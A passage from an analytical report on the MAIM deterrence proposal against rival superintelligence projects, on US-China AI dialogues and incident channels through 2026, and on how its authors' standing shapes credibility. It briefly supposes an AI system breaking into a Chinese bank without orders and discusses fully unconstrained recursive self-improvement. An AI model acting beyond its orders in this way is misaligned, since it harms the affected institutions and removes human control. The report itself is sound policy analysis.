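| MIRI, 2025 | Advanced chipmaking or large concentrations of computing power | The United States and China | Both, with an earlier and more visible line |
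| Mazarr, undated | No attack on the other side's AI | The United States and China | Convergence on restraint |

Only MAIM and the two alternatives from its critics offer China a clear part to play at the outset. The two race proposals can't become focal points between rivals, because they describe what one side should do to beat the other. But they still affect how China sees the other proposals. A Chinese official who reads the commission's recommendation has reason to see MAIM as part of the same campaign, particularly since the paper proposing MAIM also includes a plan to keep the United States competitive and restrict the spread of advanced AI chips. Proposals that an American may see as competing schools of thought look in Beijing like several Americans explaining how China might be held back.

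MAIM has become a focal point for analysts. Mazarr calls it probably the most widely discussed answer to the problem, and even its critics argue in its vocabulary of red lines and maiming attacks. This shared vocabulary makes disagreement easier to follow, but a government cannot learn from the debate which arrangement its rival has adopted. Analysts have also proposed alternatives faster than they have ruled them out. Critics who found MAIM unstable did not agree on a replacement. Abecassis would stop development earlier, while Mazarr would protect it from attack.

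The proposals overlap most on automated AI research. Aschenbrenner expected it to open the decisive phase of the race, and the MAIM proposal would draw its line there. The scientists at the 2024 Beijing dialogue also wanted to ban AI systems from improving themselves without explicit human approval. Two governments, each trying to guess which activity the other feared most, would have good reason to choose this one. The Beijing wording may suit them better than MAIM's, because a government can require human approval at home without threatening anyone.

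If such a line emerged, it would mark where governments had agreed to warn each other or ask for an explanation. It would not settle what happens if the explanation is unsatisfactory. Hendrycks and Khoja would have states escalate step by step, Mazarr would rule out attack in advance, and Stokes would want an exercise held beforehand to learn what the president was willing to do.

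## What governments did after the AI proposals appeared

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published the MAIM proposal in March 2025. Over the next twenty months, the White House issued a national AI plan, Congress told the Pentagon to prepare for AGI, and the American and Chinese presidents discussed AI at three summits. The table pairs each main official step with the outside idea it most resembles and grades how far governments took up that idea. A high grade does not mean that the idea caused the step.

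| Date | Official step | Nearest outside idea | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan | Winning the race against China | 3, wording borrowed |
| 26 July 2025 | China publishes a plan for global AI governance | Shared safety rules | 2, discussed |
| 24 November 2025 | Trump orders the Genesis Mission | The US-China Commission's Manhattan Project for AGI | 3, wording borrowed |
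| 18 December 2025 | Trump signs a defence act with an AI Futures Steering Committee | Official planning for a rival's AGI | 4, built into an institution |
| 25 September 2026 | The United States and China announce an AI dialogue and an incident channel | A hotline for AI emergencies | 4, built into an agreement |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi discuss limits on AI in Shenzhen | Human control of military AI | 4 by the American account, 3 by the Chinese |

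In none of these steps did a government threaten to disable a rival's AI project, which would be level 5.

### Washington and Beijing make plans

In the AI Action Plan, American officials recommended building datacenters and power plants faster, selling American AI to allies, and enforcing chip export controls more strictly. They described AI as a race that the United States had to win. They set no red line for other countries and proposed no action against foreign projects.

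Two of their recommendations bear on MAIM. They wanted the intelligence agencies to collect and share more information about foreign frontier AI projects, which a government would need to detect an intelligence recursion. They also wanted the datacenters that run AI on the government's most sensitive data to withstand attacks by the most capable states. Hendrycks and Khoja regard a rival that fortifies its projects and refuses transparency as a likely aggressor. The American recommendation covered datacenters for military and intelligence work, not for training frontier systems, but a Chinese analyst might not be able to tell which kind a fortified building was.

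The goal of dominance came before the MAIM proposal. Three days after taking office in January 2025, Trump signed an order making it US policy to strengthen the country's global dominance in AI, and told his staff to write a plan for doing so within 180 days. The White House accepted public comments until mid-March and received more than 10,000. Officials kept the goal, although they had time to consider the argument that a bid for dominance would invite sabotage.

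Three days after the Action Plan appeared, Premier Li Qiang presented China's plan for global AI governance in Shanghai and proposed a new international organisation for AI cooperation. In August 2025, China's cabinet set targets for spreading AI through the economy, including a rate of use above 70 per cent by 2027 for new-generation AI devices and agents. This fits Mazarr's description of a government that cares as much about applying AI as about building the best model. Beijing also wants to lead, and its latest five-year plan sets the goal of taking the "commanding heights" in science and technology, according to War on the Rocks.

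Under the Genesis Mission order, the Department of Energy is to combine the government's scientific data and supercomputers into a platform for AI models and agents that speed up research. In the order, Trump compared the effort's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The US-China Commission had made the same comparison a year earlier, but for a programme to acquire AGI, which the order does not set as a goal.

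Congress came closer to the outsiders' concerns. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* describes a provision in the final version of the fiscal 2026 defence authorization bill. It required the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, led by the deputy secretary of defence and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee was to write policy for AI more advanced than any that existed, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". It was also to study adversaries' work on advanced AI, including any pursuit or development of artificial general intelligence, and then develop options for countering it.

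Preparing to counter a rival's AGI is different from threatening to stop the rival from building it. The committee might conclude that the best defence is to disrupt the rival's project, but DefenseScoop's account of the bill mentions no such instruction. The committee's findings are due to Congress by 31 January 2027.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. Two years later, when Trump visited Beijing, the two presidents agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

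The governments gave the AI talks to their trade negotiators. Before Xi's return visit in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's offices in New York. According to War on the Rocks, the American side proposed a dialogue for notifying each other of AI-related national security incidents. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of the latest round of trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

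The White House published the results of the summit late the next evening in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The two countries would hold a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, meet next by November, and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) described the same arrangements but called the subject artificial intelligence and put the next round in November.

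The two governments described their agreement on the name differently. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Asked about this, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson replied that China valued the American position and respected the American wording, according to *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026) by the Guangzhou news outlet 羊城派. That is a polite way of declining to adopt the term. The difference does no harm when both sides know which meeting the name refers to, but a disagreement about the word "incident" would be more serious. Berkowitz noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to report.

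It is unclear whether officials held the promised November round. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the American accounts of the trip below describe only what the presidents agreed, not any working session where officials compared testing methods.

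### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought it would be good to set at least some minimum limits on superintelligence. When asked what the minimum was, he said they had not discussed definitions, as 張 (2026) reports in *特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* for the Hong Kong site HK01. At the White House the next day, he announced that the two countries would establish "joint guardrails", although in September he had been reluctant to add any in case they cost the United States its lead. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he did not explain what the guardrails would be, when negotiators would write them, or how they would apply.

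In the red-line game, each state has to know which line the other means to follow. After Shenzhen, each president knew that the other wanted some line, and each had reason to think the other knew this too. That is progress if either had doubted it before. But they still need to know which line, just as the strangers in New York would still need to know where to go if they had only agreed to meet. Unlike the strangers, the presidents can call each other.

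Bessent was more specific in a television interview on 20 November. He said the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military actions (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He insisted that this had nothing to do with competition between the two countries.

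Xi's reported words were broader and could apply to a hospital's diagnostic software as well as to a missile. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), he said the two countries should strengthen communication to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The Chinese account of the September meeting had already included the same idea.

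If Bessent's account is accurate, the understanding extends the 2024 agreement on nuclear launch to every major military operation. It is also looser, because the two leaders affirmed human *control* over the launch decision in 2024, while Bessent spoke of a human being *involved*. An officer who approves a plan in the morning and lets an AI system choose the targets all afternoon would count as involved. "Major" would also need a definition, since a cyberattack that one side thought minor might shut down the other's ports.

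Each government would probably have kept people involved in major operations anyway. American policy has required appropriate human judgment over the use of force by autonomous weapons since 2012, and few generals want a machine to decide when a war begins. Governments are more tempted to remove people from decisions in areas such as cyber defence and missile defence, where waiting for a person may mean losing. An agreement covering those areas would restrain both sides more, but would be harder for either to verify.

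### What an incident channel can do

The dialogue and the channel are confidence-building measures and would not restrict either country's AI development. War on the Rocks argues that a treaty limiting AI is unlikely for now. The last agreement limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026, AI's many civilian uses would make cheating hard to detect, and neither great power wants to give up advantages it can't yet estimate.

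The Cold War offers two models for what the governments might build. One is the hotline, which eventually led to Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow under a 1987 agreement. In 2013, the United States and Russia extended the centres' role to cyber crises. The other is the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, which gave American and Soviet crews rules for operating near each other. Trump's "joint guardrails" sound more like this kind of code of conduct, which sets out what to avoid, than like a hotline, which lets leaders talk after something has gone wrong.

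Sending a warning over a hotline doesn't make it credible. According to War on the Rocks, President Obama used the American hotline with Moscow on 31 October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about cyber interference in the presidential election. How seriously Putin took the warning would have depended on what he thought Obama was prepared to do in response. A hotline also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

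A channel does not change the payoffs in the sabotage game, but it might prevent sabotage by mistake. In the earlier example of a state watching for a recursion, only 32 per cent of its alarms were correct. Suppose the state now calls its rival after every alarm and drops the matter if it hears a convincing explanation. If an innocent rival can convince it half the time and a guilty one never can, 49 per cent of the remaining alarms will be correct. If a guilty rival succeeds a quarter of the time and an innocent one still succeeds half the time, the figure is 42 per cent. If a guilty rival is as convincing as an innocent one, the figure stays at 32 per cent, and the state misses half of the recursions it would otherwise have caught.

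In 1961, CIA analysts considered two cases, a believable warning about a stray missile and a dubious assurance that an alert was defensive. An AI incident could resemble either. If an American company's system broke into a Chinese bank without orders and Washington called before Beijing noticed, the call would be believable because it admitted something embarrassing. The same call would sound like an excuse if thousands of systems were already attacking Chinese networks.

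Officials could see without help from think tanks that AI could cause a crisis. War on the Rocks reports that, during the American operation against Iran in the spring of 2026, a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly "started a war" between the United States and China. The Cuban missile crisis similarly showed officials the need for the original hotline, which people had been proposing for years.

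### The campaign for MAIM

The organisations behind the MAIM paper wanted the government to adopt its strategy. The Center for AI Safety, which Dan Hendrycks directs, has an advocacy arm that lobbies for legislation. The arm's executive director, Varun Krovi, said policymakers "must put this strategy into action" (Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*). He praised the paper's recommendations as the most implementable approach yet to national security in the age of AI, but he named no official who intended to implement them.

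Krovi addressed American policymakers and promised that the strategy would ensure American leadership. This is a sensible way to win support in Washington, but it is awkward for a regime that a second government must also accept. MAIM's threat of sabotage applies to an American bid for dominance too. Leadership is different from dominance, but a Chinese official who read the statement might still conclude that the strategy was meant to let the United States lead while deterring everyone else.

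The paper also covers keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other hostile actors and strengthening American competitiveness, and official policy matches these two parts much better than it matches deterrence. The US government has controlled exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has subsidised domestic chip factories under a law passed in August 2022. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department also restricted China's access to advanced chips in overseas datacenters. The first two policies came more than two years before the paper and the third extends the first, though an advocate could still count all three as adoption.

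### Telling influence from coincidence

Four kinds of evidence help show whether a proposal changed policy or merely resembled it: distinctive wording, timing, a named channel between the author and the decision, and a judgement of what officials would have done anyway.

Wording is the easiest evidence of influence to check, but also the easiest to misread. To take invented figures, suppose a historian thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the MAIM paper influenced an official text. If the phrase "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" had a 20 per cent chance of appearing in the text with the paper's influence and a 0.01 per cent chance without it, finding the phrase would raise the historian's estimate above 99 per cent. If the word "superintelligence" had a 60 per cent chance of appearing with the paper's influence and a 40 per cent chance without it, finding the word would raise the estimate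 only to 14 per cent.

The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" shares a word with the title of *Superintelligence Strategy*, but the word has different meanings. Hendrycks and his co-authors reserve it for AI that surpasses people, whereas Trump uses it for AI in general. Officials renamed the technology without adopting anyone's theory about it. In September, the White House's website listed "Lead the World in AI" among the president's priorities. By November, when the site published The White House's *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America's Security* (2026), the entry read "Lead the World in SI".

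Like the commission, the Genesis Mission order compares its effort to the Manhattan Project, but the Department of Energy would have made the comparison without the commission's influence. Its laboratories grew out of that project, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright had been calling AI the next Manhattan Project for months before the order.

A proposal can't have influenced decisions made before it was published, but being published first doesn't prove influence. Stokes published his recommendations on AGI in August 2026. Eight months earlier, Congress had ordered the Pentagon to study adversaries' AGI, and in May Trump and Xi had agreed to hold a dialogue. His recommendations may have influenced the details of the September agreement, but not these earlier decisions. Timing doesn't rule out MAIM's influence on anything in the table, but the same is true of any other proposal published before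 the summer of 2025.

The best evidence that an outside idea had reached a government would be an official naming its source. Without that, a historian could look for an author who joined the government, a witness whose testimony reappears in a bill, or a staff member who asked a think tank for draft language. The Pentagon's steering committee is the most promising case for finding such a link. The US-China Commission, which advises Congress, had put AGI first among its recommendations thirteen months before the law, and "artificial general intelligence" was an unusual phrase for a defence act. But AI companies, RAND researchers and MAIM's advocates were all using the phrase by 2025, so the wording suggests outside influence without identifying a particular source. Drafts of the provision and the calendars of the staff who wrote it would be more informative.

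As far as is publicly known, the dialogue and the incident channel came about through officials. The presidents agreed to them in Beijing, and Bessent and He Lifeng negotiated them. They became part of the trade talks, probably because Bessent and He were already running those talks. Outsiders such as the Institute for Security and Technology's delegation were discussing related ideas in China in April 2026. They may have helped Chinese officials understand what the Americans wanted, but nobody has named them as the source.

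The hardest question is what officials would have done without the proposals, because nobody can observe that. One approach is to focus on a proposal's specific requests, which officials would be less likely to reach by themselves than its general theme. The MAIM paper made at least four such requests of governments.

| Request in the MAIM paper | Nearest official step | Likely reason for the step |
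|---|---|---|
| Explain escalation ladders to rivals | A channel for incidents, with no agreed list of incidents | Fear of accidents |
| Keep the ability to spy on and sabotage rival projects | More intelligence on foreign AI projects | Ordinary competition |
| Build datacenters far from cities | The Department of Energy offered sites such as its Idaho laboratory for datacenters | The government already owned the land |
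| Eventually allow inspections | Bessent expected both sides to exchange testing practices | Safety of new models |

Each official step resembles what was proposed, but each has a simpler explanation. The Idaho site, for example, is in a desert, which fits the MAIM proposal, but the department chose it for its land and power. If officials had moved a planned datacenter out of a city and cited exposure to attack, the MAIM paper would deserve serious consideration as the cause.

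By these tests, outsiders have the strongest claim to have influenced the steering committee, and a weak claim to have influenced the other American and joint steps in the table. The tests also count against MAIM's deterrence proposal, since officials did not take up its most distinctive requests. They are harder to apply to Beijing, where observers seldom see a draft or learn who advised whom.

### Hearings and secret plans

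Presidents' plans and summit announcements don't show whether a senator has asked a witness about MAIM, a member of a parliament has raised it in debate, or a Chinese spokesperson has answered a question about it. One such exchange would move MAIM from level 1 (ignored) to level 2 (discussed) on the adoption scale. The two levels are easy to confuse, because ruling out any such exchange would require searching hearing transcripts, parliamentary records and ministry briefings in several languages.

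A declared threat would be much harder to overlook, because a government that wants to deter a rival has to make sure the rival hears the threat. American presidents said for years that they would not allow Iran to have a nuclear weapon, and in June 2025 the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. An American or Chinese warning of that kind about AI datacenters would have been front-page news.

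Governments may still have undeclared plans. Military cyber units prepare attacks in secret, and a classified annex to the steering committee's report could include options for disabling a Chinese project. Such activity can take years to become public. Researchers discovered the Stuxnet worm in 2010, but journalists did not publish a detailed account of the American and Israeli operation behind it until 2012.

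Secret preparations would let a government carry out MAIM's threat, but they would not deter anyone who didn't know about them. One government could tell the other privately, and the trade negotiators now have a channel for it. A historian might then find a level 5 threat in the archives that nobody can see today. Bessent's public comments after Shenzhen suggest a different policy. He told his interviewer that American AI companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. In the MAIM paper, a lead that grows too large prompts rivals to attack it.

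## How an author's standing affects credibility

Officials passed over MAIM's most distinctive requests, though they could easily have known who was making them. Eric Schmidt had run Google and chaired two official bodies on military technology, Alexandr Wang ran a Pentagon contractor, and Dan Hendrycks was explaining the paper in Washington within about a week of publishing it.

An author's standing affects how readers treat a proposal. A famous name gets it read. Expertise makes people more willing to believe its factual claims, such as how fast AI research could speed up. Access to officials may make it evidence of what a government intends. A stake in the outcome gives readers a reason to discount it. One job can combine several of these. The head of an arms company, for example, knows about weapons, meets generals and profits from selling to them.

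### Eric Schmidt's positions and investments

Schmidt was Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011, then executive chairman of the company and later of its parent, Alphabet, until January 2018. In 2016, while still at Alphabet, he became the first chairman of the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon on adopting new technology. He held that post until 2020 and also chaired the National Security Commission on AI until it closed in October 2021. He then founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a private successor led by the commission's former executive director. When the MAIM paper appeared in March 2025, he was serving on a congressional commission on biotechnology. He took over Relativity Space, a rocket company, the same month.

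These positions brought attention. The Russian technology site CNews, in *В США предлагают не дать развиваться ИИ в других странах* (2025), described the three authors as highly authoritative figures in the American AI industry. Its headline attributed their idea to people "in the US", which a hurried reader could take to mean the government. In September 2026, an opinion piece on the progressive news site Common Dreams called Schmidt "anything but a technophobe" and cited his paper as a warning against racing. Readers can reasonably take such a warning more seriously from a man who made his fortune in computing than from a lifelong opponent of technology. But running Google gave Schmidt no special knowledge of whether Chinese leaders would order an attack on an American datacenter.

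It is harder to tell what he knows about official intentions. In a TED talk in spring 2025, he described how a country losing the AI race might steal its rival's code and eventually bomb its datacenter. He said that nuclear-armed opponents were already having conversations of this kind. A foreign intelligence officer would want to know whether he had heard this from American officials. His record makes that possible, but he had long been a prominent donor to Democratic campaigns and a Republican was now president, so his ties to Washington may not have extended to the people in office.

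Schmidt also has commercial interests in AI and drones. CNBC reported in 2022 that he and firms connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the AI commission, though it found no sign that he had broken ethics rules. He was an early investor in the AI company Anthropic. A press report that SoylentNews reposted in March 2025 said his company White Stork was developing autonomous drones. In July 2025, another of his drone companies, Swift Beat, agreed to supply Ukraine.

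These interests could bias him in either direction. The three authors opposed a government Manhattan Project for AI, which might have absorbed the companies he had invested in. But MAIM would leave those companies' datacenters vulnerable to attack, and would forbid the fully automated research that might make the companies most valuable. An investor who supports limits on his own investments is arguing partly against his interest, which should make him more believable on that point. A drone maker, however, benefits from tension between great powers.

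Schmidt's later statements make his advice harder to interpret. In August 2025, he and Selina Xu wrote in the *New York Times* that Silicon Valley should stop fixating on superhuman AI, and pointed to China's emphasis on using existing AI. It is consistent to believe that a race to superintelligence would be dangerous and that people talk about it too much. But Schmidt was now telling Americans to think less about superintelligence, while MAIM, which he helped propose, works only if both governments believe superintelligence would be decisive.

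In a 2026 talk, transcribed in *AI Could Be Dangerous* on the hostile blog meaninginhistory, Schmidt recalled working with the first Trump administration and the Biden administration to restrict China's access to advanced chips. He said that "we were very successful, collectively" but that the policy was largely beginning to fail. He also said that China was now within six months of the United States, having estimated a year earlier that it was one to two years behind. This history is a credential for an American audience, but a Chinese official would learn from it that one of the people who proposed a balance between the two countries had also worked to hold China back and was proud of it.

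### Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks

Wang founded Scale AI, a company that prepares the data used to train AI systems. In January 2025, he took out a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* telling President Trump that America must win the AI war. According to SoylentNews, Scale signed a Defense Department contract for AI agents to help with military planning the week the MAIM paper came out. A Chinese reader would have found it hard to see him as neutral.

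Few outside authors could expect better access to the White House than Wang had. Michael Kratsios, a former managing director of Scale, the company Wang co-founded, became Trump's science adviser in March 2025 and was one of three officials who signed the AI Action Plan that July. Yet the plan did not include MAIM's threat of sabotage. Nobody has shown that Wang pressed the idea on Kratsios, so the omission does not prove that Kratsios considered and rejected it.

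Wang had co-authored a proposal to stop states from rushing to build superintelligence. In 2025, Meta invested billions of dollars in Scale and hired him to run its Superintelligence Labs, which is trying to build superintelligence (Anews, *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming*, 2026).

On 22 November 2026, Wang published an essay on X titled "Superintelligence is Arriving". According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he wrote that it was hard to imagine people controlling "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". This is close to the process that the MAIM paper proposes states deter by threatening sabotage. Wang asked the AI industry to take "meaningfully different actions" from those it was taking, but the passages that journalists quoted contain no threat between states.

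He defended Meta's record in a follow-up post, which ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces. He said that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months and that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had called on all laboratories to spend most of their computing power on serving customers instead of on self-improving AI. Such a limit would be a real restraint, but it would also suit a company with billions of users.

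Wang's essay attracted attention at once. VOA reported that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, reposted it and called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, neither of which Wang had asked for. The previous week, at a summit in Shenzhen, President Trump had said that the United States opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology.

Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Ansari's argument that too many engineers and scientists at AI companies had issued warnings for Congress to ignore. But Wang conceded in his follow-up that the leaders of other laboratories had already said much of the same, so his warning added less evidence than his position at Meta suggests. He wrote the essay after an Anthropic researcher claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, with help from the company's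 AI. Common Dreams noted that nobody had yet verified the claim, and Wang's position gave him no special authority to judge it.

Hendrycks has more technical expertise than his co-authors. He helped create some of the most widely used tests of AI capabilities, and his Center for AI Safety organised a 2023 statement on the risk of human extinction from AI that the heads of the leading AI companies signed. He also advises Elon Musk's company xAI and, since November 2024, Wang's company Scale, for a symbolic salary of one dollar each. These salaries give him little financial reason to favour either company, though he was advising Scale when he and Wang wrote the paper.

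In the podcast *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks said he had spent the previous week in Washington, including in the Eisenhower building, where much of the White House staff works. He thought national security officials interested in AI had received the paper well. He wanted officials to be familiar with the strategy so that it would be "the main thing lying around" when AI suddenly became urgent. Jess Gorkin's campaign for a hotline had served a similar purpose before the Cuban missile crisis.

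Hendrycks did not claim to know what Beijing intended. He said he was describing where the world might be later, and that he did not think the idea had been on China's radar. He also said that competition largely determines what AI companies do, whatever their leaders' personalities, and that most of their "safety noises" make little difference. If so, his co-author Wang's signature is almost no evidence of how Scale or Meta will behave. In November 2026, Wang took the opposite view, writing that leaders mattered more than ever.

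### How a think-tank author became an official

Jacob Stokes has the most relevant expertise of the four on China and deterrence. According to the US-China Commission's *Jacob Stokes Bio* (2024), he has written about China's nuclear build-up and managing the risks of military AI. He also worked for the commission, which years later recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI, and served on Joe Biden's national security staff when Biden was vice-president. In the introduction to *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026, he described his method as "informed speculation".

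Journalists emphasized his former job more than his expertise. The Bulgarian site Dir.bg began its headline with "Съветник на Обама" ("Obama's adviser"), although the article itself said he had advised Biden.

| Source | Description of Stokes |
|---|---|
| USCC, biography | Think-tank fellow who once served on Vice President Biden's staff |
| Wilkins, headline | "Former Obama Admin Official" |
| Dir.bg, headline | "Obama's adviser" |
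| TechRadar, summary | "A US national security officer" |

Wilkins's headline is accurate because Biden's staff belonged to the Obama administration. But that administration had ended more than nine years earlier, and the president in 2026 came from the other party. Stokes's service shows that he knows how the White House works, but it doesn't show what Trump would do about a Chinese AGI project. TechRadar's summary dropped the word "former", which made a private scenario look almost like an official threat.

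The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards. The OECD's entry *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) described the study as "suggesting military strikes", but Stokes had recommended an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene. An AI system wrote the summary, and the monitor warns readers not to treat its entries as official OECD views. An official who found the entry in a search might remember the OECD's name but not the warning.

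A foreign reader would have learned little from Stokes's own disclaimers. When he worked at the United States Institute of Peace, which Congress funds, his Lawfare author page stated that his views were "strictly his own". Institutions routinely attach such notices whether or not officials privately agree with the author.

### Which names persuade Americans

Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss tested the effect of an author's name in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951). They gave Yale students articles on four topics, including whether it was possible to build an atomic submarine. They told some students that the submarine article was by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime atomic bomb laboratory, and others that it was from *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper. Across the four topics, a net 23 per cent of students moved towards the article's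 position when they trusted the source, compared with about 7 per cent when they did not.

Four weeks later, the difference had almost disappeared, because students still remembered the arguments but no longer connected them with the sources. This suggests that a famous author has the most influence while the article is still news. Readers might also remember the idea of bombing datacenters after they have forgotten who proposed it and how tentatively.

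More recent experiments on foreign policy have found that the effect of a cue depends on the issue. In *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues* (2017), Alexandra Guisinger and Elizabeth Saunders compared partisan and expert cues across a range of international issues in a large survey experiment. A speaker's party mattered most on issues where Americans had already split along party lines, while information from experts had more influence on less polarised issues. This finding fits the success of the 2007 article on abolishing nuclear weapons, whose authors included senior figures from both parties. It also suggests that experts on AI deterrence will have more influence before the parties take opposing sides.

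James Golby, Peter Feaver and Kyle Dropp drew on nearly 12,000 interviews for *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force*. Some participants learned what senior military leaders thought of a proposed intervention abroad before giving their own opinion. The leaders' opposition reduced support for the intervention more than their approval increased it, though both shifts were only a few percentage points. If former officials have the same effect, they will probably find it easier to undermine a threat of sabotage than to win support for it.

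The arguments in an article may matter more than its author's standing. In *The Long-Lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (2018), Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby randomly assigned online workers and a separate group of elites, including journalists, academics and government staff, to read one of five opinion articles or none. On average, reading an article moved opinion by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the effect lasted at least a month. Elites were only slightly harder to persuade than the public. But the experiment compared reading an article with not reading one, so it does not show how much the author's name contributed.

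None of these experiments compared a former official with someone who had never held office. They also measured opinions, and an American can agree that the government should threaten sabotage without believing it would carry out the threat.

Polls suggest that technology executives start at a disadvantage. In a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 82 per cent of American voters said they did not trust technology executives to regulate AI themselves. The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 59 per cent of American adults had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, as did 55 per cent of the AI experts it surveyed. But 62 per cent of the public also had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. These questions concern how companies and governments handle AI at home, so a voter who does not trust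 technology executives to regulate AI might still value Schmidt's judgment about China.

### The same article in two capitals

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989), by the economists Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons, shows that a message one audience would believe in private can lose its credibility when a second audience is listening, and that a second audience can also make a message credible when it would not be in private. An author who writes about deterrence has at least two audiences, because he wants his own government to adopt the proposal and a rival government to believe it. What impresses one government may alarm the other.

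The effect of closeness to Washington depends on whether the proposal is a shared limit or a threat. Suppose, using invented numbers, that when both countries keep a limit, Beijing gains 2 if the limit is fair and loses 3 if it conceals an American advantage. If Washington ignores the limit, Beijing neither gains nor loses. When the author has no ties to Washington, Chinese officials think there is a 50 per cent chance that the United States will keep the limit and an 80 per cent chance that it is fair. Accepting it is then worth 0.5 on average. When the author is close to Washington, they put the chance that the United States will keep the limit at 90 per cent, but the chance that it is fair at only 50 per cent. Accepting it is now worth −0.45 on average, and their greater confidence in American compliance increases the expected loss.

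A threat can be credible without seeming fair, so being close to the president helps an author make an American threat credible. But MAIM requires Beijing to accept an arrangement as well as believe a threat. Schmidt's work on chip controls might make the threat more credible, but it makes the arrangement look like another attempt to contain China. Joint groups such as IDAIS avoid much of this suspicion, but they don't propose such threats.

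Hendrycks's podcast is an example of this problem. He told American listeners that a double-digit percentage of the top researchers at leading American AI companies were Chinese nationals whom Beijing could extort through their families. He also thought the United States should improve its ability to spy on foreign projects and should prepare cyberattacks on datacenters and the power plants around them. The threat needs such preparation to be credible, but in Beijing the same remarks could make him sound like an advocate of cyberwar against China. He also said that very strong secrecy at American companies would make the balance less stable, which should have reassured Chinese readers who got to that remark.

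Chinese commentators paid close attention to Stokes's ties. Global Times noted that the founders of his think tank, CNAS, included Kurt Campbell, who later ran Asia policy at the White House, and warned of a "revolving door" between such institutions and the government. The concern is reasonable, since people do move between CNAS and government. The newspaper also quoted Stokes as saying that the task was to "work backwards from the science to the policy implications", and took this as an admission that he had aimed to influence policy from the start. It treated the silence of most mainstream American media as indulgence of war fever. By that standard, either attention or neglect in the United States would have counted against him.

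Guancha, a nationalist Shanghai news site, was more careful in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026). It said that a think-tank report is not a decision by the American government, though it thought that discussing such strikes openly would poison the atmosphere. It reported that Stokes had compared his approach to the way policymakers once learned about nuclear weapons, which makes the remark about working backwards sound like a method of study. It also quoted William Hartung, an American arms analyst, who called an attack based on how China might use its datacenters extremely reckless. American objections to a proposal therefore affect its reception in China too. They make the threat look less likely to be carried out, but Chinese commentators can also quote them to condemn the proposal.

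China's foreign ministry seems to treat official and private statements differently. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting knowledge from American AI models to train their own. The ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, rejected the accusation the next day, the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reported in *中国外交部:中美都是AI大国 应加强合作* (2026). Two weeks earlier, Xinhua had reported another spokesman's reply to social media posts by individual American officials about Chinese technology firms. The ministry does not appear to have replied publicly to Stokes, whose proposal was far more threatening. But spokespeople usually answer what reporters ask, and reporters may not have asked about Stokes.

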